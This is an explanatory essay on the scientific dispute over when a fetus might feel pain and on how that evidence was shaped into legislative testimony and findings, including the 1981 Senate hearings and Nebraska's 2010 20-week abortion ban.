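Doctors can directly observe a baby born at 23 weeks, who is the same age as a 23-week fetus still in the womb. Thill calls it a paradox that hospitals assess and treat pain in very premature babies while medical societies deny that fetuses of the same age can feel it. She says five pain scales have passed rigorous testing in extremely premature babies, and all five use facial expressions.

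Thill acknowledges limits to comparing very premature babies with fetuses. The babies are usually critically ill, whereas most fetuses are not. Repeated medical procedures may also change how the babies' nervous systems develop. Babies who have spent at least 40 days in intensive care respond more strongly to harmful stimuli than healthy newborns of the same corrected age.

Fitzgerald draws nearly the opposite conclusion from studies of premature babies. Nurses often prick a baby's heel to take blood, so researchers can compare the baby's response with its response to a light touch or routine care. In babies born before 28 weeks, the prick caused no specific change in movement, and a diaper change had a greater effect. Between 28 and 36 weeks, a prick and a touch caused the same leg reflex, though facial expressions began to differ at around 33 weeks. Fitzgerald also reports that activity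 in the cortex is mostly spontaneous until 30 to 31 weeks, when it starts to follow sensory input. In work that was still under review in 2024, the connections involved in locating a sensation matured before those involved in its unpleasantness.

These findings make it risky to read a 23-week fetus's movements as signs of pain, but they are weaker evidence that it feels nothing. A very immature baby might find both the prick and the diaper change unpleasant, or might feel the prick without being able to show it. Thill suggests that some premature babies and fetuses go still when harmed because they lack the energy for anything else. This would explain the missing reactions, but it makes her hypothesis harder to test, since both movement and stillness could indicate pain.

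The observations conflict to some degree. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which babies' faces responded specifically to invasive procedures at 28 to 30 weeks, several weeks before Fitzgerald's date, but not at 25 to 27 weeks. Thill says that scales combining several signs can distinguish harmful from harmless stimuli better than any single sign. More recordings of premature babies could narrow this part of the dispute, although they would measure only responses.

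Ibis Reproductive Health, a research organization that supports abortion rights, answers the paradox differently. Doctors treating a premature baby weigh risks and benefits for the baby alone, while drugs for a fetus also put the pregnant woman at risk. This explains why the two patients might be treated differently, but not why only the baby would feel pain. For that, Ibis points to neurological and biochemical differences between life before and after birth.

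### Children born without most of the cortex

The most direct challenge to the cortical view comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born with fluid in place of most of the cerebral cortex but usually have an intact brainstem. In 2007 the neuroscientist Björn Merker described such children smiling, laughing, crying and responding to people they knew, and argued that the upper brainstem can support consciousness. If these children feel pleasure and distress, a full cortex is not necessary for feeling, and the late development of the cortex does not rule out fetal pain.

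There are three objections to the argument. Some cortex often survives in these children, and it may do more than its size suggests. A brain that develops without a cortex may also reorganize itself, so that its brainstem takes on functions it would not have in a typical fetus. Finally, smiles and cries are behavior, so they are open to the same doubts as a fetus's grimace, though the children's responses are much richer and depend on who is present.

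Even if the argument succeeds, a child's brainstem has had months or years longer to mature than a 22-week fetus's. Dominsky and Solt make a related point about newborns with severe malformations of the cortex. Such cases weaken the claim that pain requires a mature cortex, but they don't show that the structures a fetus already has are enough for pain.

Derbyshire adds evidence from adults. Brain scans of people in pain show activity in a set of regions often called the pain matrix. Two people born unable to feel pain showed activity in these regions when researchers applied a harmful stimulus. Another patient had extensive damage to several of the same regions and still felt pain. Derbyshire concludes that the cases "largely dissociate pain from the cortex." They undermine the idea that the pain matrix produces pain, but the injured patient still had other parts of the cortex, so that case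 cannot show that a person could feel pain without a cortex.

People interpret the same result in opposite ways depending on their theory of pain. Lee and colleagues cite a study of premature babies at about 32 weeks, in which those with significant brain injuries made the same facial expressions during a heel prick as those without. They take this as a sign that the expressions may not reflect conscious pain. Someone who thinks pain arises in the brainstem could equally conclude that both groups were in pain.

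### How the reviews have shifted

The RCOG concluded in 2010 that a fetus "cannot experience pain in any sense" before 24 weeks. It added that pain was unlikely even after that, because chemicals in the womb keep the fetus in a continuous sleep-like state. By 2022 it had stopped relying on the argument about sleep. Dominsky and Solt explain that fetuses in the last weeks of pregnancy are awake roughly 9 to 21 percent of the time, and that sounds and vibrations can rouse them. In *Fetal analgesia*, an editorial that favors pain relief for fetuses, Bellieni, Doheny and colleagues (2024) consider the idea of special protection in the womb refuted. But the observations of wakefulness come from near the end of pregnancy, so they don't show whether a 22-week fetus is ever awake.

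The RCOG now concludes that fetal pain is unlikely before 28 weeks. Its previous position set an earlier date and called pain before then impossible. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) takes a firmer position. Its current statement says that a fetus has no capacity for pain until after at least 24 to 25 weeks, which is more certain than the evidence allows if the cortex may not be necessary for pain. The Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, calls the statement's references out of date in *The ACOG Should Reconsider Fetal Pain*.

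Derbyshire made the most striking change of position. In 1999 he argued that real pain required about 12 months of development after birth. In 2020 he and John Bockmann, who disagree with each other about abortion, concluded that neuroscience could not rule out fetal pain before 24 weeks. Derbyshire (2026), in *If we cannot be sure about fetal pain, what should we do?*, says that by about 18 weeks the fetal brain is complex enough for a simple, immediate kind of pain. Dominsky and Solt caution that an author's change of mind is not evidence in itself, so its weight depends on the reasons for it. The main reason was evidence that pain might not need the cortex.

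| Review or statement | Year | Conclusion about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2005 | Pain unlikely before the third trimester |
| RCOG | 2010 | Impossible before 24 weeks |
| Derbyshire and Bockmann | 2020 | Possible from as early as 12 weeks |
| SMFM | 2021 | Unlikely at the age of many fetal procedures |
| RCOG | 2022 | Unlikely before 28 weeks |
| Thill | 2023 | Possible in the first trimester |
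| ACOG | Current statement | No capacity until after at least 24 to 25 weeks |
| Derbyshire | 2026 | Hard to dismiss from about 18 weeks |
| Dominsky and Solt | 2026 | No established threshold |

Recent work has widened the range of credible views on when consciousness begins, but has not settled the question. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) dates the connections between thalamus and cortex to about week 25 and says that brain activity before birth could support basic consciousness. *Can We Talk About Fetal Consciousness?* (2026) reports that publications on the subject have grown rapidly and that scholars disagree about whether consciousness requires emotion, memory or will.

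*A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) gives the best available measure of opinion in the field. It polled people at two conferences on consciousness in 2025, one of them devoted to infants, and 247 of the 1,135 registered participants replied. Forty-four percent thought consciousness first develops in the womb at around 24 weeks or later, 13 percent chose an earlier date, 29 percent chose birth or some point after it, and 14 percent gave no date. The question concerned consciousness in general, and people who answer such surveys may not be typical of the field. Still, a legislature could not accurately write that scientists agree the fetus is conscious at 22 weeks, or that they all reject the idea.

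### Disagreements about facts and about the word "pain"

Better instruments might establish some of the disputed facts. Thill's date for when fibers from the thalamus reach the subplate differs from that of Lee's team by up to ten weeks. Thill and Fitzgerald disagree about whether those early connections can function as a sensory pathway, and about how well very premature babies distinguish harm from touch.

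Other disagreements come from what "pain" means. In 1979 IASP added a note to its definition of pain saying that each person learns the word "through experiences related to injury in early life." Many readers took this to mean that pain involves understanding that one is in pain. A fetus could never meet that standard, and a newborn probably couldn't either, so Derbyshire once concluded that pain begins 12 months after birth. Benatar and Benatar (2001) replied in *A Pain in the Fetus* that he had confused the concepts and misread the data.

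Derbyshire now distinguishes being in pain from knowing that one is in pain, and thinks a fetus might be capable only of the first. IASP's current definition of pain, revised in 2020, allows for pain in beings that cannot communicate. In *Terminology matters* (2024), Canepa and colleagues still ask whether the definition suits fetuses and newborns, since they may be unable to judge what they perceive.

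The simpler meaning of pain is the relevant one for a law about suffering, because a dog that has no concept of pain can still suffer from a broken leg. Adopting this meaning removes the argument that pain cannot begin until after birth, but it does not end the dispute. Fitzgerald says that the RCOG looked for "the most immediate and limited" experience of pain in its 2022 review, which is much the same as what Derbyshire has in mind. The RCOG still found it unlikely before 28 weeks.

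The remaining disagreement is about how brains produce experience at all. More precise dates for the growth of nerve fibers would not resolve it, because even with a complete map of the fetal brain at 22 weeks, researchers would still need a theory of which parts are enough for feeling. Any finding that cites only anatomy relies on such a theory without stating it.

### The earlier mistake about newborns

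Supporters of fetal pain laws often point out that doctors were wrong about pain in newborns and operated on many of them without pain relief. Thill describes how early researchers of the nervous system concluded that young infants lacked the brain structures for pain, and how clinicians then disregarded the infants' signs of distress.

The history shows that drawing confident conclusions from anatomy can seriously harm patients, particularly those who can't object. It also shows that doctors could correct their practice without solving the problem of consciousness. As Derbyshire observes, the 1980s trials showed that an untreated stress response was harming babies, but did not prove that newborns feel pain.

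This argument is weaker when applied to a fetus at 22 weeks. A full-term baby's thalamus and cortex have been connected for months by birth, so someone who believes that pain requires a connected cortex can agree that newborns feel it. In the survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, three-quarters of respondents thought that newborns are conscious, and only 9 percent thought they are not. The old error was about beings that have these structures, so it is weaker evidence that a fetus can feel pain without them. A legislator who hears that science "was wrong before" should ask whether the earlier mistake was of the same kind.

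### Precaution and its costs

Even a modest chance that a fetus feels pain seems to justify giving it opioids during an abortion in the later second trimester. In the usual surgical procedure at that stage, the doctor removes the fetus in parts, so the pain could be severe if the fetus is sentient and still alive. It might even be worse than an adult's because, as Thill notes, the nerve pathways that dampen pain do not develop until after birth. The added burden would be small, since opioids are familiar drugs and fetal surgeons already know how to give them. The history of newborn surgery also shows the danger of waiting for certainty.

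Derbyshire replies that precaution is a clear guide only when one mistake is plainly worse than the other. Here the drugs also carry risks, many of them to the woman. Lee and colleagues report that general anesthesia was once a leading cause of death from abortion, which is why doctors moved away from it. A dose of fentanyl large enough to reach the fetus through the woman's bloodstream might stop her from breathing properly. Doctors could show that anesthesia saved lives in newborn surgery, but no trial could show such a benefit to a fetus in an abortion.

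This reply is most convincing against general anesthesia and much less convincing when the doctor is already passing a needle into the fetus. Dominsky and Solt report that some hospitals increasingly give painkillers directly to the fetus during selective feticide, in which a doctor ends the life of one fetus in a multiple pregnancy. They favor judging each procedure separately, based on how likely and how severe any suffering would be and on the risks of the drugs.

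Claiming certainty about fetal pain can do harm, whether the claim is that fetuses feel pain or that they don't. In 2008 the anti-abortion group Americans United for Life, in *Fetal pain legislation women deserve to know*, called fetal pain "an accepted medical fact" and cited a consensus that the sensory connections for it are present at 20 weeks. Those connections alone do not amount to feeling pain, and a woman who believes the claim may suffer needless distress or accept a riskier anesthetic. Derbyshire once wrote that women considering abortion "can be assured" that fetuses do not experience pain. A woman who relied on that might have declined fetal pain relief she would otherwise have wanted.

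Derbyshire no longer offers that assurance, but he doesn't think his change of mind supports new restrictions. He would leave pain relief to the conscience of the people involved. In his 2022 presentation, he said that a pain so uncertain and simple is "insufficient to demand changes in the law."

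## The scientists and campaigners behind the laws

Derbyshire kept his view of the science separate from his view of the law, but many of the people who argued about fetal pain before legislatures did not. Anti-abortion groups drafted bills and supplied some of the doctors who testified in support. Some of the scientists who argued against the bills in print had ties to abortion clinics or abortion-rights groups.

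### The 1981 hearings on when life begins

The campaign for fetal personhood is older than the one about fetal pain. *What Personhood Means* dates it to the 1960s, when opponents of abortion turned from religious arguments to constitutional ones. They never agreed on what rights a fetal person would have. The essay argues that this vagueness helped them, because people who disagreed about contraception or civil rights could still unite behind the word "personhood".

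In 1981 abortion opponents tried to base personhood on biology. Senator Jesse Helms sponsored the Human Life Bill, which Time's *The Battle over Abortion* traces to a Washington lawyer, Stephen Galebach. It stated that human life "shall be deemed to exist from conception", so that states could ban abortion again. On April 23 a Senate subcommittee opened two days of hearings, to which it invited only doctors and scientists, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *To a packed gallery*. Hymie Gordon, a geneticist at the Mayo Clinic, testified that life is present from conception by every criterion of molecular biology. Other witnesses pointed out that a fertilized egg has the same genetic makeup as the adult it may become.

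J. Philip Wogaman, the dean of a theological seminary, asked to testify, but the Senate staff refused. He told the Monitor that anyone could agree an embryo is alive and human, but that this was not the question. Most of the witnesses had explained when a new organism begins, and the bill used their answer to settle who has a constitutional right to life. Going from one to the other requires a moral and legal judgment, and the subcommittee had excluded the people trained to examine it.

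According to a count by William Brennan, an anti-abortion professor, seven scientists testified at the hearing that a human being exists from conception, and only Leon Rosenberg, a geneticist at Yale, denied that this was a scientific matter (cited in Terzo, 2019, *Proabortion media bias distorts government hearing*). Brennan complained that the New York Times covered Rosenberg's remarks at length, with his picture, but quoted none of the other seven on the science.

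The two sides also disagree about who had the chance to speak. Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (1981), a student editorial supporting abortion rights, complained that the subcommittee did not invite abortion-rights groups and told its witnesses never to use the word "abortion". *Scientists Attest to Life Beginning at Conception*, from Eternal Perspective Ministries, which opposes abortion, quotes a physician who said that the other side was invited but could not produce one expert to say that life begins later. Even if that is true, it does not answer Rosenberg's view that the question was not one for scientific experts.

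Science News' *NAS Enters Human Life Bill Debate* (1981) reported that the National Academy of Sciences, the country's most prominent scientific society, sided with Rosenberg within days. Its members resolved that science cannot determine when an embryo becomes a person, and that the question is one of moral or religious values. The resolution did not dispute the biology, so a scientist could accept everything Gordon said about cells and still vote for it.

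The Human Life Bill never became law, but the campaign group Americans United for Life republished the testimony forty years later in *The Beginning of Human Life* (Lejeune, Mathews-Roth and colleagues, 2021).

### Reagan's speech and *The Silent Scream*

President Ronald Reagan made fetal pain a national issue. In a 1983 essay quoted in Christianity Today's *President Reagan Authors Antiabortion Article* (1983), he wrote that doctors know unborn children "respond to pain". On January 30, 1984, he told a convention of religious broadcasters that doctors confirm that aborted fetuses "often feel pain, pain that is long and agonizing", according to the text at the Reagan Library (1984). This was a stronger claim, because a response to harm shows only nociception, not felt pain.

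When reporters asked where the claim came from, the White House said it was based partly on a 1981 article by John Noonan, a law professor, in an anti-abortion journal, the Human Life Review (1984). A spokesman for ACOG, the obstetricians' college, said the college knew of no evidence that a fetus perceives pain. William Hogan, a doctor and member of the college, disagreed and cited textbooks on fetal development.

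Reagan received a letter of support from doctors two weeks after the speech, and later recalled that 24 of them had signed it. The letter described the fetus's "remarkable responsiveness" to pain, touch and sound, then concluded that Reagan was on firm ground in saying a fetus can feel pain, making the same leap as he had. Two doctors and a lawyer set out the supporting evidence in a paper that Americans United for Life has since reissued in *Fetal Pain and Abortion* (Collins, Zielinski and Marzen, 2021). The three wrote openly that pain mattered to the campaign because it lets people identify with what the fetus feels, whereas a list of fetal organs persuades them only by analogy.

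Joseph Sobran, a prominent columnist, made the strategy explicit in the Human Life Review in the spring of 1984. He called pain a "winning issue" because opponents could not dismiss it as theology. But he warned his allies against relying on pain alone, because the goal was to end legal abortion "pain or no pain". In 2010, Colb suspected that some supporters of Nebraska's law saw pain as a first step, as Sobran had.

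The film *The Silent Scream* soon illustrated the argument with an ultrasound recording of an abortion at 12 weeks. Its narrator, Bernard Nathanson, a former abortion clinic director who had come to oppose abortion, points to a blurry image and says the fetus is opening its mouth to scream. According to Christianity Today's *Some Prochoice Advocates Acknowledge Prolife Impact of Film Depicting an Abortion* (1985), after Reagan said that Congress would act quickly if every member saw the film, the distributor donated 544 copies, enough for all 535 members and the nine Supreme Court justices. Anti-abortion groups paid for more copies for state legislators.

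Specialists found serious faults in *The Silent Scream* that a legislator who watched only the cassette would not have heard about. An obstetrician told Christianity Today that the model Nathanson presented as a 12-week fetus was the size of one at 16 to 20 weeks. Others told Time that the scream might be a yawn, or that the "mouth" might be the gap between the chin and the chest.

The abortion-rights movement responded with its own publicity. The National Abortion Rights Action League (NARAL) toured 30 states with women's accounts of abortion, including illegal ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Silent Scream’*, 80 editors, reporters and public relations agents also formed a group to advise the movement. They stayed anonymous because they feared their employers and retaliation, and they made a film to train advocates, particularly doctors, for television appearances. By 1985, a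 doctor speaking publicly on either side might have had help from a campaign without the audience knowing.

### Model bills and Nebraska

Campaign groups offer legislators model bills that a state can copy with small changes. In 2008 Americans United for Life described one that would require doctors to tell women that a fetus at 20 weeks is "fully capable of feeling pain" and to offer anesthesia for the fetus. Five states already required doctors to give women some information about fetal pain or tell them where to find it, and at least nine had considered such bills in 2007. Pimentel (2023) told a Nebraska committee in *Written Testimony of Danielle Pimentel* that the group also testifies for bills it favors.

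Some people appear at several stages of the campaign. Teresa Collett, a law professor, published an article on fetal pain legislation in 2003 and submitted it to a House subcommittee when she testified there in 2005. The 2008 case for the model bill cites the article in three footnotes, one of them for the claim that a fetus may feel pain at 11 to 13 weeks or earlier. Collett also testified for Nebraska's bill in 2010. This isn't improper, but a legislator who met the same claim in an article, a hearing record and a model bill might mistake one source for three.

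Nebraska's bill came from campaigners too. In an article for the Diocese of Lincoln, a lobbyist for the state's Catholic bishops wrote that National Right to Life and Nebraska Right to Life drafted it with input from its sponsor, Mike Flood, the Speaker of the legislature. The lobbyist also credited David Reardon, who researches complications after abortion, as an author of a second abortion law that year. That law requires doctors to screen women for the kind of risk factors Reardon studies.

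Flood presented his bill as a response to "new medical evidence", according to *Bill would prohibit abortions at 20 weeks* (2010) in the legislature's newsletter, Unicameral Update. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1103* (2010) lists ten witnesses in favor, including Flood, nine against and none neutral at the hearing on February 25, 2010. Four doctors testified in favor and one against. Two of the four in favor, Ferdinand Salvacion and Thomas Grissom, represented National Right to Life.

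The legislature's newsletter introduced Salvacion as a pain physician from Illinois, and ABC News' *Proposed Abortion Bill Focused on When Fetus Feels Pain* (2010) called him an associate professor of medicine. Neither mentioned that he spoke for the organization that had helped write the bill.

The hearing still influenced the bill. Tiffany Campbell, a mother from South Dakota, described aborting one twin at 22 weeks to save the other, which the bill would have forbidden because her life was not at risk. The committee then added an exception for abortions that preserve the life of another unborn child. It also changed the age limit from 20 weeks of gestation to 20 weeks after fertilization, rewrote some of the findings and approved the bill five to three.

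National Right to Life expected other states to copy the law. By 2013 a dozen had passed similar bans, according to the ABA Journal's *Does science support fetal-pain bills?*

### The scientists' parts

Kanwaljeet Anand had unusual authority as an expert witness because his trials in the 1980s had helped to change how doctors treat newborns. In 2004 the federal government called him to defend its ban on partial-birth abortion in court. *Painfully unaware*, in the Christian magazine WORLD, reports that the National Abortion Federation, which had sued, tried to stop him from testifying. He told the court what he believed about fetal pain but, according to Baptist Press, conceded that no study proved it. Anand has said that he does not oppose abortion, and The Chronicle of Higher Education notes that he does not argue for restricting it. His independence makes him more credible, but his concession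 is just as important to a legislature. Supporters of Nebraska's law relied partly on doctors' testimony to the 2005 House hearing, where Anand was a witness, according to the Lincoln Daily News (2010).

Maureen Condic, a neurobiologist at the University of Utah, testified in 2013 for a federal bill modeled on the same idea. In *Condic Testimony* (2013), she grants that pain is complex but defines it "in the simplest sense" as an aversive response to something noxious. A reflex meets that definition, which removes much of the dispute. According to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *Committee Holds Hearing on Bill to Limit Abortions*, she also told the subcommittee that the earlier babies are born, the more strongly they respond to pain. The stronger response may be evidence of greater pain, but it may equally reflect an immature spinal cord, since very young babies also pull away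 from a light touch.

Campaigners sometimes cite scientists who have not agreed to help them. Supporters of the bans cited Björn Merker's work on children born without most of the cortex. In a 2013 New York Times report by Pam Belluck, Merker said that the work had only "marginal bearing" on fetal pain and that he had not known of its use in the abortion debate. He declined to say more because politics had "infected" the issue. Merker may have underrated the relevance of his findings, but a committee could have asked him how far they applied.

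Legislators may question professional bodies less than individuals because the bodies carry more weight. ACOG represents doctors whom abortion laws regulate, so it has an interest in the outcome, but that does not make it wrong, any more than National Right to Life's interest makes Salvacion wrong. Agreement among such bodies can also be weaker evidence than it seems. The ABA Journal notes that both the 2005 JAMA review and the 2010 review by Britain's Royal College concluded that pain is felt in the cortex, so an error on that point would undermine both.

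An inquiry that looks official needs the same care. For its earliest dates, the 2008 case for the model bill also cites the Rawlinson inquiry, a 1996 British commission on fetal sentience, and lists the government's printing house as the publisher. A legislator can't tell from the publisher's name who appointed the commission, who paid for it or which scientists it heard.

When Derbyshire published his change of mind in 2020, he became valuable to people who had once argued against him. In a 2006 BMJ article, *Can fetuses feel pain?*, he had argued against fetal pain. Its web references include the federal fetal pain bill of the time and a briefing from the Pro-Choice Forum, a British group. Given that history, his conclusion that early pain is possible did not suit his politics, so listeners reasonably suspect that the evidence persuaded him.

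Nicholas Fisk changed his mind in the opposite direction. He had led the experiment in which fentanyl reduced the fetal stress response, and he once considered early fetal pain "a major possibility". Later research on the brain convinced him that pain "is not possible at all" before 24 weeks, according to a passage from the Times in Hot Air's *The science of fetal pain is more complex than people think* (2013). Campaigners can quote whichever convert they prefer, but a legislator learns more by asking each man which result changed his mind and whether the other knows of it.

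### The undisclosed ties of the JAMA authors

The 2005 review by Lee and colleagues was part of a political debate from its first sentence, which describes a federal bill to require warnings and offers of fetal anesthesia. The team concluded that doctors should not have to discuss fetal pain in abortions before the third trimester. Opponents of such bills have cited the review ever since.

Within a day of publication, newspapers reported that the article had not disclosed two authors' abortion-related work. Eleanor Drey, one of the five authors, was medical director of an abortion clinic. According to The Vindicator's *JAMA Conflict of interest possible in report on fetal sensations*, Susan Lee, the lead author and a medical student, had worked for NARAL. Both said they had not seen this as a conflict of interest. Catherine DeAngelis, the journal's editor, said nobody had told her and that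 she would have published the information. She stood by the article, which reviewers had found sound. In Catholic News Agency's *Catholic JAMA editor moves to center of fetal pain report storm*, she adds that it was only a review of other people's data, not original research.

The American Council on Science and Health defended Drey by arguing that running a clinic is expertise, and that nobody would object if the director of a children's hospital wrote about pediatrics. That is a good reason to let Drey write the article, but it doesn't justify leaving out her post, especially as the bill would have imposed duties on clinics like hers. DeAngelis's defense is also weaker than it sounds, because readers of a review depend on its authors to decide which studies count. Catholic Exchange's *Congressional Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Fetal Pain* reports that Anand attacked the article on this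 point at the House hearing, saying that it included evidence inconsistently and that nobody could replicate it.

In 2016 James Agresti, who runs a conservative-leaning research group called Just Facts, asked JAMA to retract the review. Retraction Watch's *Pro-lifers call for JAMA to retract 2005 paper about fetal pain* (2016) reports that he cited newer research and the authors' ties, including a third author's work in an abortion clinic. The journal refused, telling CBN News, a Christian broadcaster, that the authors had met its 2005 disclosure rules. The journal's editor said the review was never meant as the last word, according to Lucas's *Prominent Medical Group Dismisses Evidence Babies Feel Pain in Abortions* (2016).

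Refusing to retract the article was right. New findings are a reason to write a new review, and even Michael New, an anti-abortion scholar who disliked the article, was reluctant to see it retracted for that reason. The undisclosed ties were a reason to publish a note alongside the article. They had no bearing on whether the connections between thalamus and cortex work at 22 weeks, and anyone can investigate that by reading the studies the team cited.

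### Choosing and questioning witnesses

A committee should ask every witness who invited them, who paid for their travel, who helped prepare their testimony and whether they worked on the bill. It should print the answers beside the witness's name wherever the testimony appears. Nebraska's committee did part of this, and its record shows that two doctors represented a group that had drafted the bill. The same rule would have put Lee's work for NARAL and Drey's clinic on the first page of their review. Members can use these affiliations to decide what to question, but they still have to judge the evidence.

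Members should also ask how closely a witness's own research bears on the claim. An anesthesiologist knows which drugs keep a fetus still, and an embryologist knows when nerve fibers grow, but neither learns from that work which brain structures produce feeling. It helps to ask first what was observed, then what theory links it to pain, and only then what the witness thinks of the bill. Condic's definition of pain and Anand's concession matter most when the witness explains the theory. Members can ask any witness to name a result that would change their mind and the best scientist who disagrees with them. The committee can then invite that scientist, along with the researchers whose studies the bill relies on.

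Legislative hearings need separate witnesses for moral questions. If the Senate subcommittee had heard Wogaman, or a philosopher who favored the bill, its members would have had to discuss why being a living human organism makes something a person. Britain's Warnock committee, which advised the government on embryo research in the 1980s, directly addressed the moral question. *The beginning of becoming a human* recounts that the committee called answers about when life begins "complex amalgams of factual and moral judgements" and asked instead at what stage people could justifiably destroy an embryo.

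A hearing can have a lopsided witness list without being rigged, because scientists sometimes agree. Seven biologists out of eight may be a fair sample of opinion on when an organism begins. The better sign of capture is that one side controls the question. The 1981 subcommittee asked when life begins, turned away a man who thought that was the wrong question and, if the student editorial is right, forbade the word for what the bill was about. Other signs are doctors appearing on only one side, no neutral witnesses, and a bill that leaves the hearing unchanged. By these tests, Nebraska's hearing was mixed. Campaigners wrote the bill and dominated the medical testimony, but opponents spoke in nearly equal numbers, and the committee changed the text to cover a case like Campbell's.

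The Warnock committee heard from about 300 experts and organizations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public, but it never published them. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* points out that nobody outside the committee could therefore see how they had influenced its recommendations. A committee on sentience should publish every submission, including those it rejects, and explain in writing why it preferred one expert's account to another's.

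## Turning disputed evidence into legislative findings

Speaker Mike Flood introduced LB 1103, Nebraska's ban on abortions from 20 weeks postfertilization, on January 21, 2010. The bill already contained six findings, five weeks before the committee heard any witnesses. By the final vote in April, legislators had softened the main scientific claim and replaced three of the findings with two new ones.

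### From bill to law

The table compares *Legislative Bill 1103* (Nebraska Legislature, 2010), as Flood introduced it, with the law that passed. The five final findings appear in the state code under the heading *Legislative findings* (Nebraska Legislature, 2019).

| | Bill in January 2010 | Law in April 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Abortion Pain Prevention Act | Pain-Capable Unborn Child Protection Act |
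| Term for age | Gestational age, defined as age from fertilization | Postfertilization age |
| Structures for pain | The fetus has them by 20 weeks | There is "substantial evidence" that it has them by 20 weeks |
| Evading stimuli | Substantial evidence by 20 weeks | Unchanged |
| Anesthesia in fetal surgery | Routine from 20 weeks | Unchanged |
| Pain from abortion | Substantial evidence that the methods used from 20 weeks would cause it | Removed |
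| Anesthesia for the woman | Does not prevent fetal pain, according to "expert testimony" | Removed |
| Stress hormones | Not mentioned | Rise even before 20 weeks; pain medication reduces the response |
| State's interest | A "valid" interest in reducing pain | A "compelling" interest in protecting lives |

The amendment corrected the bill's term for age without changing when the ban began, though the new term can suggest a two-week shift. The bill already counted "gestational age" from fertilization, which is not how doctors use the term, so the limit was always about 22 weeks by doctors' count.

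People kept confusing the two scales. The Diocese of Lincoln's *Legislature adopts two pro life bills* gives the limit as 20 weeks of gestation and, two sentences later, as 20 weeks after fertilization. Venzor wrote that the act bans abortion three to four weeks before viability, apparently by subtracting 20 weeks after fertilization from Flood's figure of 23 to 24 weeks of gestation. The gap is one or two weeks when both are measured on the same scale.

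One of the findings the committee removed began "Expert testimony confirms", although the committee had heard no experts when Flood introduced the bill. The drafters may have meant testimony given elsewhere, such as the 2005 hearing in Congress, but they didn't identify it. No other finding named any kind of source or mentioned the pregnant woman.

Another removed finding compared abortion with the treatment of animals. It cited laws on laboratory animals, painless slaughter and hunting methods, and claimed a state interest in preventing pain to "sentient and nonsentient creatures". A nonsentient creature cannot feel pain, so the drafters either wanted to cover a fetus whose sentience was in doubt or misunderstood the word. Colb later argued that the act's supporters should worry about animals too, a comparison the drafters had already made. But the laws they cited allow people to kill animals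 and regulate only the method, so they are an awkward model for a ban on killing. The final version instead claims an interest in protecting lives.

In *Introducer's Statement of Intent LB 1103*, Flood (2010) described an interest in "reducing or preventing actions that inflict pain". He still defended that rationale on March 30, when the full legislature adopted the committee's version by 38 votes to 4. According to Unicameral Update's *Senators advance 20-week abortion ban* (2010), he said in that day's debate that the bill recognized the state's interest in protecting the unborn from pain.

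Nobody seems to have publicly explained why the claim about physical structures became weaker. The Nebraska Legislature's committee statement lists the new title, the new term for age and the replaced findings, but not this change.

The floor debate was about things other than the findings. Senator Danielle Conrad, who opposed the bill, offered five amendments on March 30, and none concerned them. One would have replaced the 20-week limit with viability, judged case by case, but it failed 6 to 27. Three would have widened the exceptions for the woman's health, and they also failed. The Nebraska Legislature's *Summary Sheet* (2010) shows that the fifth passed, delaying the law until October so that both sides could prepare for litigation.

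The bill passed on April 13 by 44 votes to 5, with every member voting, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Journal* (2010). The governor signed it the same day. Brad Ashford, the committee chairman, had voted against sending the bill to the floor but supported it in the final vote.

### Reading the five findings

In its opening finding, the legislature states that there is substantial evidence that a fetus has "the physical structures necessary to experience pain" by 20 weeks after fertilization. A claim about evidence is easier to defend than a claim about the fetus because it can be true while scientists still disagree, but it is also less informative. The legislature could have written just as accurately that there was substantial evidence that a fetus of that age lacks a necessary structure, a connected cortex.

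Everyone agrees that a fetus at this age has receptors in the skin and a working spinal cord. The dispute is over whether it has everything it needs for pain, which depends on whether the subplate or the brainstem can do the job of the cortex. The legislature did not list the structures it considered "necessary", so nobody can tell which theory it adopted. Ferdinand Salvacion, the pain physician who spoke for National Right to Life, was less cautious at the hearing. Unicameral Update quotes him as saying that all the necessary neurological components "are there by 20 weeks".

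The finding on movement is that fetuses "seek to evade certain stimuli" in a way that people would take for a response to pain in an infant or an adult. Fetuses do pull away from needles, but "seek" implies a purpose, and a spinal reflex has none. The comparison with adults is also weaker than it looks, because when an adult snatches a hand from a hot stove, onlookers infer pain partly from already knowing that adults can feel it. Whether a fetus can feel pain is the question in dispute.

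The legislature's finding that surgeons routinely give fetuses anesthesia during surgery from 20 weeks is true, but it leaves out their reasons, several of which are unrelated to pain. Salvacion told the committee that surgeons give it because the fetus can feel pain, and readers of the finding are likely to assume the same. When Venzor quoted the finding in a law review article, he inserted "for pain relief" in brackets after "anesthesia".

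The finding on stress hormones comes closest to describing experiments. Its first part is that fetuses younger than 20 weeks postfertilization have shown hormonal responses to "painful stimuli", and its second is that pain medication given directly to "such unborn children" reduced those responses. The 2001 study of fetal stress hormones supports the first part. The second part overstates the evidence if, as seems likely, it refers to the fentanyl experiment by Fisk and colleagues. Only the youngest fetuses in that experiment could have been under 20 weeks postfertilization, and the drug clearly reduced only one of the two hormones. Calling the needle a "painful" stimulus also assumes that fetuses can feel pain, which the finding is supposed to help prove.

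The final finding is a statement of purpose, in which the state asserts a compelling interest in protecting fetuses' lives "from the stage at which substantial medical evidence indicates" that they can feel pain. "Compelling" is a term from constitutional law, and the Supreme Court had treated the state's interest in fetal life as compelling only from viability. The stage described in the finding could change with new evidence, but the ban would stay at 20 weeks.

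The legislature did not directly find that a fetus feels pain in any of its five findings. A reader who accepts the claims about structures, movement, anesthesia and hormones still has to infer it. In the act's title, the legislature treated that inference as fact by calling the fetus "pain-capable".

The findings also cite no studies and mention no disagreement. ABC News reported at the time of the hearing that opponents had argued the research was inconclusive or faulty. Five years earlier, Lee and colleagues had concluded in JAMA that pain was unlikely before the third trimester. Legislators could have acknowledged that review even if they thought it was mistaken.

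### How the claim grew in other states

Between the start of 2010 and September 2021, 23 states passed 20-week bans, according to the Lozier Institute's *Legislative and Litigation Overview of 20-Week Abortion Laws* (2021). The institute, which opposes abortion, says that all but one of the laws refer to fetal pain in their title, findings or statement of purpose. But its entries show no such reference for Iowa or Ohio, so the exact number is uncertain.

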